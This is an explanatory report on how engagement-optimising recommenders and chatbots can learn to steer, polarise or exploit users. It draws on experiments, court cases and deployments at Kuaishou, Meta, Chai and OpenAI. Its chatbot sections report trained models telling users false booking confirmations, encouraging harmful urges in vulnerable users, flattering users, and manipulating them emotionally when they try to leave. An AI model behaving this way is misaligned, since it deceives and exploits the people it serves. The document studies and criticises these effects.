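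Each of Sparr's simulated users has a political belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and each article has a bias on the same scale. If d is the article's bias minus the user's belief, seeing the article moves the belief in proportion to

d(1 − d²)

Articles less than one unit away attract the user, and more distant ones repel them. A user at 0.2 moves right after seeing an article at 0.6, and also after seeing one at −0.9, because that article is 1.1 units away. Users who click more become easier to move. Users who keep seeing articles that don't interest them may leave for good.

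Sparr trained one recommender with an ordinary reward of 1 for every click. A second earned this reward only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, and a third only for clicks on articles at or near the centre. Neither altered reward included a measure of users' beliefs, but the recommenders learned to change those beliefs because users rarely click on articles far from their own views.

The test covered 1,000 simulated users, with up to 500 recommendations for each. It also included a recommender that chose at random and a hand-written one that tried different articles and then kept recommending whatever the user had clicked most.

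| Recommender | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written | 61% | 20% |
| Trained on all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| Trained to polarise | 59% | 18% |
| Trained to depolarise | 51% | 23% |

The polarising recommender moved users into two groups near the ends of the scale. It first gave mildly partisan users articles that matched their views, then more extreme ones. It was least effective with users in the centre, about half of whom left. Its overall click and departure rates were close to those of recommenders not designed to steer users, so a manager who watched only those rates would have had little reason to suspect polarisation. The depolarising recommender, though intended to do good, performed noticeably worse on both measures.

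These figures depend on rules that Sparr assembled from other people's research and could not check against real data. Sparr says explicitly that the thesis does not try to prove that anyone is doing this, or that current methods would make it possible. Its recommenders also learned by trial and error, and the two manipulative ones trained for a million simulated episodes. An operator could not run a million failed attempts on real users without driving many of them away, so it would first have to use its logs to build a simulator that accurately modelled how political opinions change.

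The designer only had to change the table of rewards to make the system polarising, and that finding does carry over. The type of algorithm, the information about users and the articles were the same as in the ordinary system. Any reward that counts clicks on just one kind of content has the same form, including a payment to a platform for clicks on one publisher's articles.

### What deliberate steering requires

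| Setting | Source of training data | What the policy controlled | What it earned reward for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 people | When each square paid | Choices of the target |
| Self-control test | 770 people | Order of the signals | Players' errors |
| Trust game | 232 people | Repayment in each round | Its own earnings, or equal earnings |
| Cooking game, first experiment | 25 games between people | One of the two cooks | Soups, with a bonus for some |
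| Political feed | Simulated users only | Every recommendation | Clicks on chosen kinds of article |

The human data and the networks that learned from it were both small. The amount of data was tiny compared with what a large service collects in an hour, and the network that imitated investors in the trust game had three internal cells, according to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. The logs in the first four rows did not need to contain anyone trying to steer anyone else.

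The policies did need varied data. The repayments in the trust game's log were random, and the cooking logs mixed players with different instructions, so the policies could learn how people respond to many different situations. A service that always shows each user whatever its current system ranks highest will have far more data, but it will be much less varied. LinkedIn avoided this problem by making some of its logged decisions at random. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks partly to limit the errors that a simulated player makes in situations the log never covered.

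Control over the user's surroundings was much harder to obtain than data. In the two-square game, the program set every reward the player could receive, and the player had no other source of information about the squares. In the self-control test, the program needed no information about the individual player because it controlled the entire sequence. Users of a real app have opinions about what they want before they open it, and they can close it. The lab players had agreed to finish a set task for payment, whereas users leaving was the main obstacle for Sparr's polarising recommender.

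Every policy also had a target that a computer could measure during the game. Minutes watched, purchases and returns to an app are easy to measure in this way. Political beliefs are harder, although Sparr's simulation suggests that clicks on particular articles might serve as a substitute. None of the policies needed a measure of harm, and the selfish trustee would have learned the same strategy whether its investors were amused or upset.

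### From small games to platforms

Effects outside the laboratory would probably be much weaker. The two squares were interchangeable, so the program had no existing preference to overcome, and a wrong choice cost a cent at most. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare their rule's effect, 1.16 standard deviations, with that of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. A meta-analysis they cite estimates the average effect of nudges at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

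If an effect of 0.04 applied in the two-square game, players would choose the target about 50.7 per cent of the time instead of 69.8. An experiment with 157 people would not detect an effect that small, but it would be a major success on a large video service, where far smaller gains count. The average effect of a nudge is also a poor guide to the effect of a policy that adapts to each person's responses over thousands of decisions.

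In some respects, a company could do more than these experiments show. Dezfouli and colleagues trained each program once and tested it once. They point out that researchers could retrain the simulated player on the new results and repeat the process until people behaved as desired, which is how commercial services already develop their policies. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues chose many details of their rule arbitrarily and regard its effect as a lower bound on what such a rule could achieve in the game. Both teams also had only a single sitting to affect each person, whereas an app may have years.

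A more recent experiment, *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), is closer to real recommender use because its participants had preferences of their own. It measured those preferences, then gave participants choices through personalised recommendation algorithms with different objectives. Participants chose options with higher expected value when the algorithm optimised only for their benefit. The algorithm's objective can therefore affect the quality of people's choices even when they know what they like.

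The games most resemble deployed systems in their control of timing. The program in the two-square game could decide when each square paid, but could not increase the total it paid. LinkedIn's notification policies have the same kind of control. An app that held back news of likes and messages until a user's interest flagged would be using a similar tactic, and its behaviour log would record whether the user came back. The experiments make it plausible that a policy could learn this tactic from such a log, but they cannot show how strongly people would respond when the reward is a message from a friend instead of a cent.

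## Trading, gambling and other services where users spend money

Players in the two-square game stood to lose a few cents. A betting site, a trading app or a live-streaming service could train a policy on the same kind of log with deposits, trades or gifts as the reward, and users would pay for much of what the policy gained. Part of the harm can be measured, because a betting site's log records every stake and loss, but the log doesn't show whether customers could afford their losses or regretted them. Many people are content with what they spend on betting or on a favourite streamer.

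Spending can also be far more unequal across users than viewing time, which cannot exceed 24 hours a day. On a hypothetical betting site with 1,000 customers, 950 lose £10 a month each and are happy to stop there, while 50 have lost control and lose £400 each. The 50 supply £20,000 of the site's £29,500 monthly takings. If they lose 10 per cent more, the site gains £2,000, slightly more than the £1,900 it would gain if everyone else lost 20 per cent more. A policy rewarded for takings can therefore increase its reward most through those 50 people. It can find them without data labelling them as addicted, because deposits at 3 a.m. and rising stakes predict high takings.

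In the worked example of calm items and teasers, counting later reward made the policy worse for the user. When users spend money, counting later reward can make the policy better for them, because they can run out of money. Suppose that heavy promotion brings in £400 a month from a customer for six months, until their savings are gone, while restraint brings in £60 a month indefinitely. Restraint is worth more only if the discount factor is above about 0.973 per month. An engineer who applies the common value of 0.99 to daily decisions has chosen a monthly factor of about 0.74, and the policy will promote heavily until the savings are gone.

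### Gifts on Kuaishou's live streams

Kuaishou has reported a large effect on spending. Viewers of its live streams can buy virtual gifts for the streamer. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that treats each viewer and streamer as having a relationship to develop over time. The state covers the viewer, the streamer and their history together, such as time watched and gifts sent. The action is a number that moves the streamer up or down the viewer's ranking. Separate networks estimate how many clicks, longer views, follows and gifts the relationship will produce in the long run, and the operator chooses which estimates to use. The team used the estimates for follows and gifts on the live-stream feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's international app, and used watch time on Kuaishou's short-video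 feed.

Gifts are hard to learn from because only about one training sample in 10,000 contains one, so the team trained the networks together so that the more common clicks and views could help them learn about gifts. Encounters between the same viewer and streamer may also be far apart, and because the stored histories are short, the team could link an encounter to the pair's previous one only 47 per cent of the time. The team therefore trained another network to predict the state of the relationship at the next encounter, which also let the policy learn from first meetings.

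From July to October 2024, the policy helped rank live streams for a random 20 per cent of Kwai's users, more than 20 million people. Revenue was 38.64 per cent higher than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.43 to 60.31 per cent), but the number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.37 per cent. In a similar test on short video at the end of the year, watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. These results are closer to the small gains from Kuaishou's earlier retention system.

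If all the live-stream revenue came from gifts, these figures imply that the average gift-giver spent about 32 per cent more. The reward counted every gift as 1, regardless of price, so training did not directly favour expensive gifts. People may have given more often, or the policy may have brought them closer to streamers to whom they gave more. The averages also do not show whose spending rose. Every gift-giver might have spent about a third more, but if a tenth of them had been supplying half of the revenue, a 63 per cent rise among that tenth alone would give the same result.

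Li and colleagues do not report how the extra spending was distributed, whether the people who paid could afford it, or whether they regretted it later. They measure "user satisfaction" by session length, watch time and the share of recommendations clicked, so a viewer who spends rent money on gifts during a very long session would count as satisfied.

The system is not purely offline, because training samples arrive from the live service in real time and the app sometimes tests a different ranking weight. The team compared it with conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic offline method, on simulated users built from a public Kuaishou log. Sessions averaged 2.3 requests with conservative Q-learning, 2.0 with an ordinary ranking model and 12.9 with the team's own method. The simulation did not include gifts, but the results give some reason to doubt that strictly offline training would have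 produced the same rise in revenue.

### What makes people trade more

Much of the reinforcement learning in finance acts on markets rather than customers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to a large literature on choosing portfolios, executing orders and making markets. In these applications, the state consists of things like prices and holdings, the action is to buy or sell, and the reward is profit. Such a program may lose its clients' money, but it is not designed to change what they do. An engagement system in a trading app acts on the customer. Its action might be a notification or a badge, and it receives a reward when the customer trades. A robo-adviser can act on the market by picking a client's investments, or on the client by learning how to get them to deposit more.

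Concern about engagement systems in trading rests partly on randomised experiments with their components. In the Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in pretend money and traded six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. They earned up to $1.70 in real money, depending on their final balance. One group also received 100 points for every purchase or sale. Every 1,200 points were worth one cent, so someone who traded every stock every week would have made about 8 cents. The group that received points made 39 per cent more trades than the control group.

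A third group saw a list of the most traded stocks. Unlike the points, the list did not make people trade more often, but the listed stocks made up 50 per cent of the value they traded, compared with 44 per cent in the control group.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran a larger experiment with tougher conditions, including a 2 per cent fee on each trade. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants had five minutes to divide between a trading app and a paid transcription task. There were over 9,000 participants, according to the FCA's page of the same name. Some received a notification about price movements every 15 seconds. Others had a 70 per cent chance of winning points each time they bought, and the points improved their odds in a draw for £10. The draw was worth about a tenth of a penny to each person.

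| Experiment | Feature | Change in number of trades |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario Securities Commission | Points worth up to 8 cents | +39% |
| Ontario Securities Commission | List of most traded stocks | no increase |
| Gathergood and colleagues | Points and a prize draw | +12% |
| Gathergood and colleagues | Frequent notifications | +11% |
| Gathergood and colleagues | Leaderboard of traders | no significant change |
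| Gathergood and colleagues | Flashing prices | no significant change |

Gathergood and colleagues suggest that the fee may explain why points had a smaller effect in their experiment than in Ontario's. Notifications also raised the share of trades in the riskiest investments by 3.5 percentage points, from 36 per cent. The notifications were only about medium- and high-risk shares, so they may simply have steered participants towards those shares.

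Neither experiment found that the features reduced people's returns. The Ontario experiment charged no fees, and its three groups finished with similar balances. In the British experiment, each extra trade lowered returns by about 0.1 percentage points, but returns varied so much from person to person that an effect of this size would have been very hard to see in the group averages. There was a clearer loss in what its participants earned outside the app, from a paid transcription task. The control group completed 15.1 transcriptions on average. All four features cut that number, by between 8 and 25 per cent, and earnings from the task fell in proportion. The flashing prices and the leaderboard had this effect even though they did not significantly increase trading.

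The differences between groups of participants matter more for a learned policy than the averages do. The leaderboard had no significant effect on the number of trades overall, but it increased trading among people with low financial literacy. A manager who looked at the average would probably drop the leaderboard, but a policy that chose who saw it could learn to show it to the people who understood investing least, if something in the log, such as which help pages they opened, helped identify them. In both experiments, however, researchers chose the features in advance and showed the same ones to everyone in a group. The results show that there are differences a policy could exploit, but they don't show that any trading app has trained one to do so.

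Records from real brokers are consistent with the experiments. Gathergood and colleagues cite research on the trading app Robinhood in which notifications about price moves of 5 per cent raised trading by 25 per cent just after they arrived. The Ontario report cites a study of another broker, where trades that followed a notification carried leverage 19 percentage points higher than other trades, so customers were betting with more borrowed money. These results are harder to interpret than those of a randomised trial, because notifications tend to go out when prices are moving anyway, but they come from people risking real savings.

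Ontario's regulator has since tested whether social features or the option of copying other traders would lead people to trade promoted stocks. More than 3,500 people used a simulated platform in this second trial (Ontario Securities Commission, 2024). According to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, the regulator's site for investors, such features push people towards particular assets, which is likely to lead to excessive risk or poor diversification. A further experiment with over 4,000 people used the techniques to help investors. Game-like features modestly improved diversification, according to Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions*.

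### Financial regulators' rules on engagement features

Rules for brokers have traditionally focused on recommendations. They may not cover prize draws or lists of popular stocks, because these are not instructions to buy anything. The Ontario report asks regulators to consider whether some of these features are similar enough to recommendations to need a response.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to address this gap directly. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed that brokers and investment advisers eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, certain conflicts of interest in technologies that predict or steer investors' behaviour. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC's New Rules on Use of Data Analytics* notes that the duty would have applied even where the firm made no recommendation. It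 also calls the definition of the technology extraordinarily broad, because it covered any algorithm, model or "similar method or process" that predicts or guides investment behaviour. That definition might have included a fairly ordinary spreadsheet. The rule would clearly have applied to a policy trained to maximise trades at a broker that earns more when customers trade more.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with others from 2022 and 2023, so the broader duty never took effect. Its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the SEC does not intend to issue final rules on them and that any future action in the area would begin with a new proposal.

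Britain has a more general rule, the FCA's Consumer Duty, which came into force in July 2023 for products still on sale and a year later for those no longer on sale. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the FCA expects them not to design features that exploit customers' behavioural biases. The duty has the advantage of applying whether or not a system counts as predictive analytics, since the same prompt might come from a marketing employee or a trained policy. Its weakness is that it depends on firms finding out how their features affect people. Finance Magnates reports that an FCA review of trading apps found that firms were aware of the need for responsible engagement but did not check that customers understood what they were doing.

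Ontario has so far relied on encouragement. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited* urges platforms to run randomised tests of how gamification features affect customers' outcomes as well as their behaviour. A platform that already tests whether a notification increases trading could measure diversification in the same test with little extra work. This would also give it the data to include diversification in the reward.

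### Gambling and the case of RTM

An English court case gives some idea of what a betting company's behaviour log contains. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, is a recovering gambling addict who used several sites, mainly those of Sky Betting and Gaming. His claim covered 2017 to 2019. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)* (2026) summarises his argument that the company unlawfully profiled his gambling and sent him personalised marketing that fuelled his addiction. The company denied wrongdoing.

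Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* reports evidence that a gambling company assigned each customer about 500 data points and updated them continuously. It received more from outside suppliers, one of which provided 19,000. RTM's side argued that the company's own data points included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether the customer was "high value". The marketing department used the data to group customers for campaigns. The data points could serve as a state, the campaign as an action and the customer's next deposits as a reward, so a company with such records has most of what offline reinforcement learning needs. Its use in gambling is therefore plausible, but the case was about profiling and consent and is not evidence that the company trained a policy this way.

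In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. *"Consent" must be assessed objectively, says Court of Appeal* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2026) recounts that the judge accepted he had the legal capacity to consent and that he wanted the marketing, and "even perhaps craved it". But she placed him in a small group whose gambling was so far out of control that consent boxes meant nothing to them. She therefore held that his consent was not free enough to count, and that the company's use of cookies, profiling and marketing were unlawful.

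The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (April 2026). It held that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer took a clear action signifying agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented. The court also rejected a suggestion, made by both the company and the UK's data protection regulator, that it might matter whether the company knew, or should have known, that its customer was a problem gambler. It held that the judge was wrong to treat the profiling as necessarily unlawful, and was not entitled to find that the company used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing.

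The case is not over. The Court of Appeal sent it back to the High Court, and the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records RTM's attempt to appeal further, listing first the issue of whether consent has a subjective element. The High Court had left remedies for a later hearing, so the courts have not settled how much of his losses, if any, the marketing caused. Even without the appeal, the 2025 judgment would not prove that personalised marketing made a gambler lose more.

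Another part of data protection law may still protect people in RTM's position. Leiu, Corner and Mant note in the *New Law Journal* that a person's vulnerability may be relevant to whether a company has treated their data fairly, particularly if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Geldards' *Unlawful data processing* mentions that the data protection regulator had earlier reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming for unlawfully processing customers' data and sharing it with third parties.

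What a company ought to know about harm to its users depends partly on what it could learn from its log. A gambling operator's log clearly shows when someone makes four deposits in one night and doubles the stake after every loss. The operator can train one model on this data to predict spending and another to predict harm, for example by predicting which customers will later ask the company to bar them from gambling. Both models may well give their highest scores to the same people, and the operator then has to decide whether to offer those people a bonus or encourage them to take a break. An operator that has the data to detect harm will not necessarily protect its customers, but it has a poor excuse for not knowing about the harm.

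A harm model would also miss some people with a gambling problem. Many never ask a company to bar them, and someone who spreads bets across several sites, as RTM did, may look fairly moderate on each. Spending is easier to model because the log records every deposit.

### Coupons, game purchases and debts

Douyin's advertising incentives, set partly with TD3+BC, are a documented case of offline reinforcement learning being used on customers. Choosing coupons is much like choosing these incentives. The state is a shopper's purchase history, the action is the size of the discount, and the reward is the sale minus the cost of the coupon. Shoppers gain from any discount they get, but the policy is rewarded for finding the smallest discount that gets each person to buy and for giving nothing to those who would buy anyway, so the most loyal customers may pay the most.

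A game allows more exploitation, because its operator may control both the offer and the player's need for it. Suppose the log shows that players who lose five times in a row often buy an extra life. A policy that controls only the offers will learn to offer an extra life after the fifth loss. If it also controls the difficulty, it can learn to cause the five losses. How far it could exploit this would depend on how many players quit instead of paying.

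In debt collection, the actions might be a text message, a phone call or an offer to settle for less, with the money repaid as the reward. The log would record that a borrower paid £200 two days after the third call, but not whether they had forgotten the bill, or had skipped a meal or taken out another loan to pay it. Borrowers cannot leave as users of an app can, so this policy would lack even that crude restraint.

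Offline training suits both of these uses because the operators keep suitable records and experiments on players or borrowers can be costly. This shows only that such policies are plausible, and the records may be misleading. If collectors phoned mainly the borrowers who sounded able to pay, a policy trained on the log might overestimate how well phone calls work and call everyone, including people who have no money left.

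## Chatbots trained on users' conversations and ratings

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a video app can show only the videos that people have uploaded, and a betting site can offer only the bonuses that its staff have set up. Even with only ten possible words at each step, a 50-word reply could take 10⁵⁰ different forms. A language model can write a new guilt trip that mentions a lonely user's divorce, while a recommender can show that user only a guilt trip that someone has already made.

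For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next reply. This state can reveal much more than a list of watched videos, because people tell chatbots what worries them. The behaviour log covers the possible actions much more thinly, since hardly any reply appears in it twice. The policy therefore has to estimate how good most replies are from similar ones in the log. Because developers can't base pessimism on how often an exact reply appears, they usually penalise the chatbot for writing too differently from an earlier version of itself.

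### How a conversation becomes a reward

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion chat app, labelled chatbot replies without paid annotators. One label marked a reply as good if the user then sent at least a set number of messages. Another marked it as bad if the user pressed the button for a different reply. A third used star ratings, but 84 per cent were the maximum of four stars, so they barely distinguished good replies from adequate ones.

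Meta has tried similar signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and written feedback. Return visits are closer to what a company wants, but they take longer to measure. Chai tracked retention for 30 days and used it to compare finished systems, not to label individual replies.

These signals are easy to misread. A user who types "leave me alone" has continued the conversation.

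### Filtering replies and changing the chatbot

Chai used its labels to train a *reward model*, a network that takes the recent conversation and a possible reply and estimates how likely the reply is to earn a good label. For each response, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged. It isn't offline reinforcement learning, because it doesn't estimate a reply's value over the rest of the conversation.

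Filtering also has a limit, since choosing the best of four drafts can make a given reply at most four times as likely. If a chatbot answers 0.5 per cent of goodbyes with a guilt trip, the filter can raise that to 2 per cent. But if developers train the chatbot to imitate the chosen replies and repeat the process, three rounds could raise it to about 27 per cent, assuming the filter picks a guilt trip whenever one is among the four drafts.

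Reinforcement learning goes further by training the chatbot directly to earn higher scores. In the form common for language models, the chatbot writes new replies during training and a reward model scores them. The reward model takes the place of users, much as simulated users do in training a recommender. Strictly offline reinforcement learning would use only logged replies and could judge each one by everything that followed it. Nie and colleagues cite an early example in dialogue, published by Jaques and colleagues in 2020.

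### Chai's tests on new users

Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue made it dull. Chai trained the reward model on a log of 50 million partial conversations. Irvine and colleagues report that, in tests on groups of 10,000 new users, filtering lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised retention by more than 30 per cent, but the largest increase in length they describe for a single test is 54 per cent.

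One 30-day test compared reward models trained on different labels, with an unfiltered chatbot as the control:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that increased conversation length the most increased retention the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves, in which content that is hard to put down lengthens visits but makes people less willing to start one. Another, simpler explanation is that people come back to a chatbot that seldom writes a bad reply.

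Using ten times as many logged examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model with ten times as many parameters added about 5. A company with a very large log therefore has an advantage that a competitor can't easily buy.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer because they find the replies captivating. Their tests, like those of the recommenders at Kuaishou and LinkedIn, did not measure whether the extra use harmed anyone.

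### What went wrong at Meta

Meta has taken this approach much further with the system that powers its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It released eight new versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day test. Seven of them increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people chatted and 19.4 per cent in how much they used the characters when they did. Nie and colleagues attribute one version's improvement mainly to its ability to send pictures without being asked.

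The main reward came from paid annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta's engineers also trained models to predict users' own reactions, but judged these models too easy to game for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to score flattery highly. It also scores clarifying questions too low, because people wait for the final answer before they react. Meta used these models' predictions only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning.

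Real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent with the twelfth version, although the reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time. The chatbot had also started to use far more emojis. Training had found replies that the reward model overrated, which is a form of the overestimation problem in offline learning. Meta's engineers now try to keep the reward model's preference rate for a new version below 65 per cent. This limit protects engagement from errors in the reward model, but it does not stop the chatbot from learning harmful tactics that keep people talking.

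### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a chatbot directly on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round of training, the simulated users rated their conversations, and an algorithm called KTO made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot then talked to the users in the next round. KTO suits commercial logs because it needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each reply, whereas many methods need a comparison between two replies to the same message.

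Each round learned from a fixed batch of conversations, and the new chatbot then produced the next batch, much as a deployed service does when it retrains. There were four settings:

| Setting | Simulated user's situation | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encouragement and practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool has failed | False confirmations, or doubts about the trip |
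| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Silence about the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Strong agreement, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had mostly behaved well.

Williams and colleagues first simulated only users who could be won over by harmful replies. In the therapy setting, they then made most users sensible and only a few gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could identify the gullible users even when their descriptions did not include this trait.

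Training can reward a chatbot for targeting vulnerable users even when they are a small minority. Suppose that encouraging a harmful urge gains one point from a vulnerable user and loses one from anybody else. If 2 in every 100 users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone loses 96 points, but encouraging only those two gains 2. The chatbot therefore scores higher if it can tell the two groups apart. Unlike user tampering, which changes users first, this can exploit a weakness they already have.

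Two remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer into releasing it. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

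Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed little change after training. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. A tester who writes like a typical user will not see how the chatbot replies to vulnerable users.

The experiment shows that ratings can produce targeted manipulation in simulation. Williams and colleagues wrote the rule that some users reward bad advice, and they acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried to optimise over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot was not much more harmful. The chatbots were small and are now old, though the behaviour also appeared in a model more than three times the size. Within six months, a much larger chatbot had a related problem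 with real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The chatbot's memory of past conversations may sometimes have made the sycophancy worse. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

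The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and the company decided to trust the users' response. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because, like the new reward, it relied largely on whether people liked the replies at the time. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

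This is the clearest case of user ratings helping to push a deployed chatbot in a direction its developer did not want. But OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of the cause, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Its account also does not measure how many people acted on bad advice.

Users' loyalty is also a poor test of whether a chatbot helps them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it faced the largest user backlash in its history and restored access to the older models, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update well before then. Retention figures would include these users whether GPT-4o had helped them or only pleased them.

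### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives the system a signal that they are about to go. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond to these goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. The team did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies by hand.

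On average, five of the apps answered 37.4 per cent of goodbyes with emotional manipulation, most often by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot hinted at something the user would miss, claimed to need the user, or described grabbing the user's arm. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai, while Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies.

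The audit can't show where the behaviour came from. A company might have written it into the characters' instructions, the model might have learned it from romantic fiction, or training on logs might have reinforced it. Chai had published its method of selecting replies for engagement two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the behaviour among the five apps. Its system may have changed before the audit, but the result suggests that what an app's characters say is not reliable evidence of how the app was trained.

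In a separate experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. On average, those who received a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages, while those told that the companion had one more thing to say before they left stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other manipulative replies also kept people longer, but by less. Curiosity and anger explained much of the effect, but enjoyment did not.

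The team also read 250 conversations in which people kept talking after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many users were being polite, and some were annoyed. Chai's simplest label would have counted every companion reply that got an answer as engaging, and Meta's ten-minute signal would have done the same for those answered quickly. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that some of these tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a reward based on return visits might discourage those tactics.

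Real chat logs contain similar patterns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations of people who used chatbots heavily, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The rest of a conversation was more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Romance may not cause long conversations, since people who want a long conversation may also be more likely to flirt. An offline learner could still give romantic replies a high value, because the log alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

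Other evidence from 2026 is less alarming. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit that infers chatbots' habits from conversations with vulnerable people, found no committed engagement strategy in how Character.AI responded to users' distress. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, which would be unexpected if it simply aimed to keep people talking. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of attachment to chatbots and robots did not show a distinct behavioural addiction.

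### Assistants with a hidden aim

A chatbot can already produce manipulative tactics when given a reason, so it may not need to learn them from a log. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Participants rated four options in an invented situation, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, then talked to an assistant and rated the options again. One option was good for the participant and three were harmful in some way.

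All the assistants were GPT-4o with different instructions. One was told to help the participant. Another was given one of the harmful options as a secret target, with 100 points for steering the participant to it, 50 for steering them to another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. Each assistant also received the participant's personality scores.

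In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases with the second assistant, compared with 28 per cent with the helpful one. (The paper's summary gives 62 and 36 per cent.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Adding the list of tactics did not significantly change these rates, so the hidden aim was enough to raise them.

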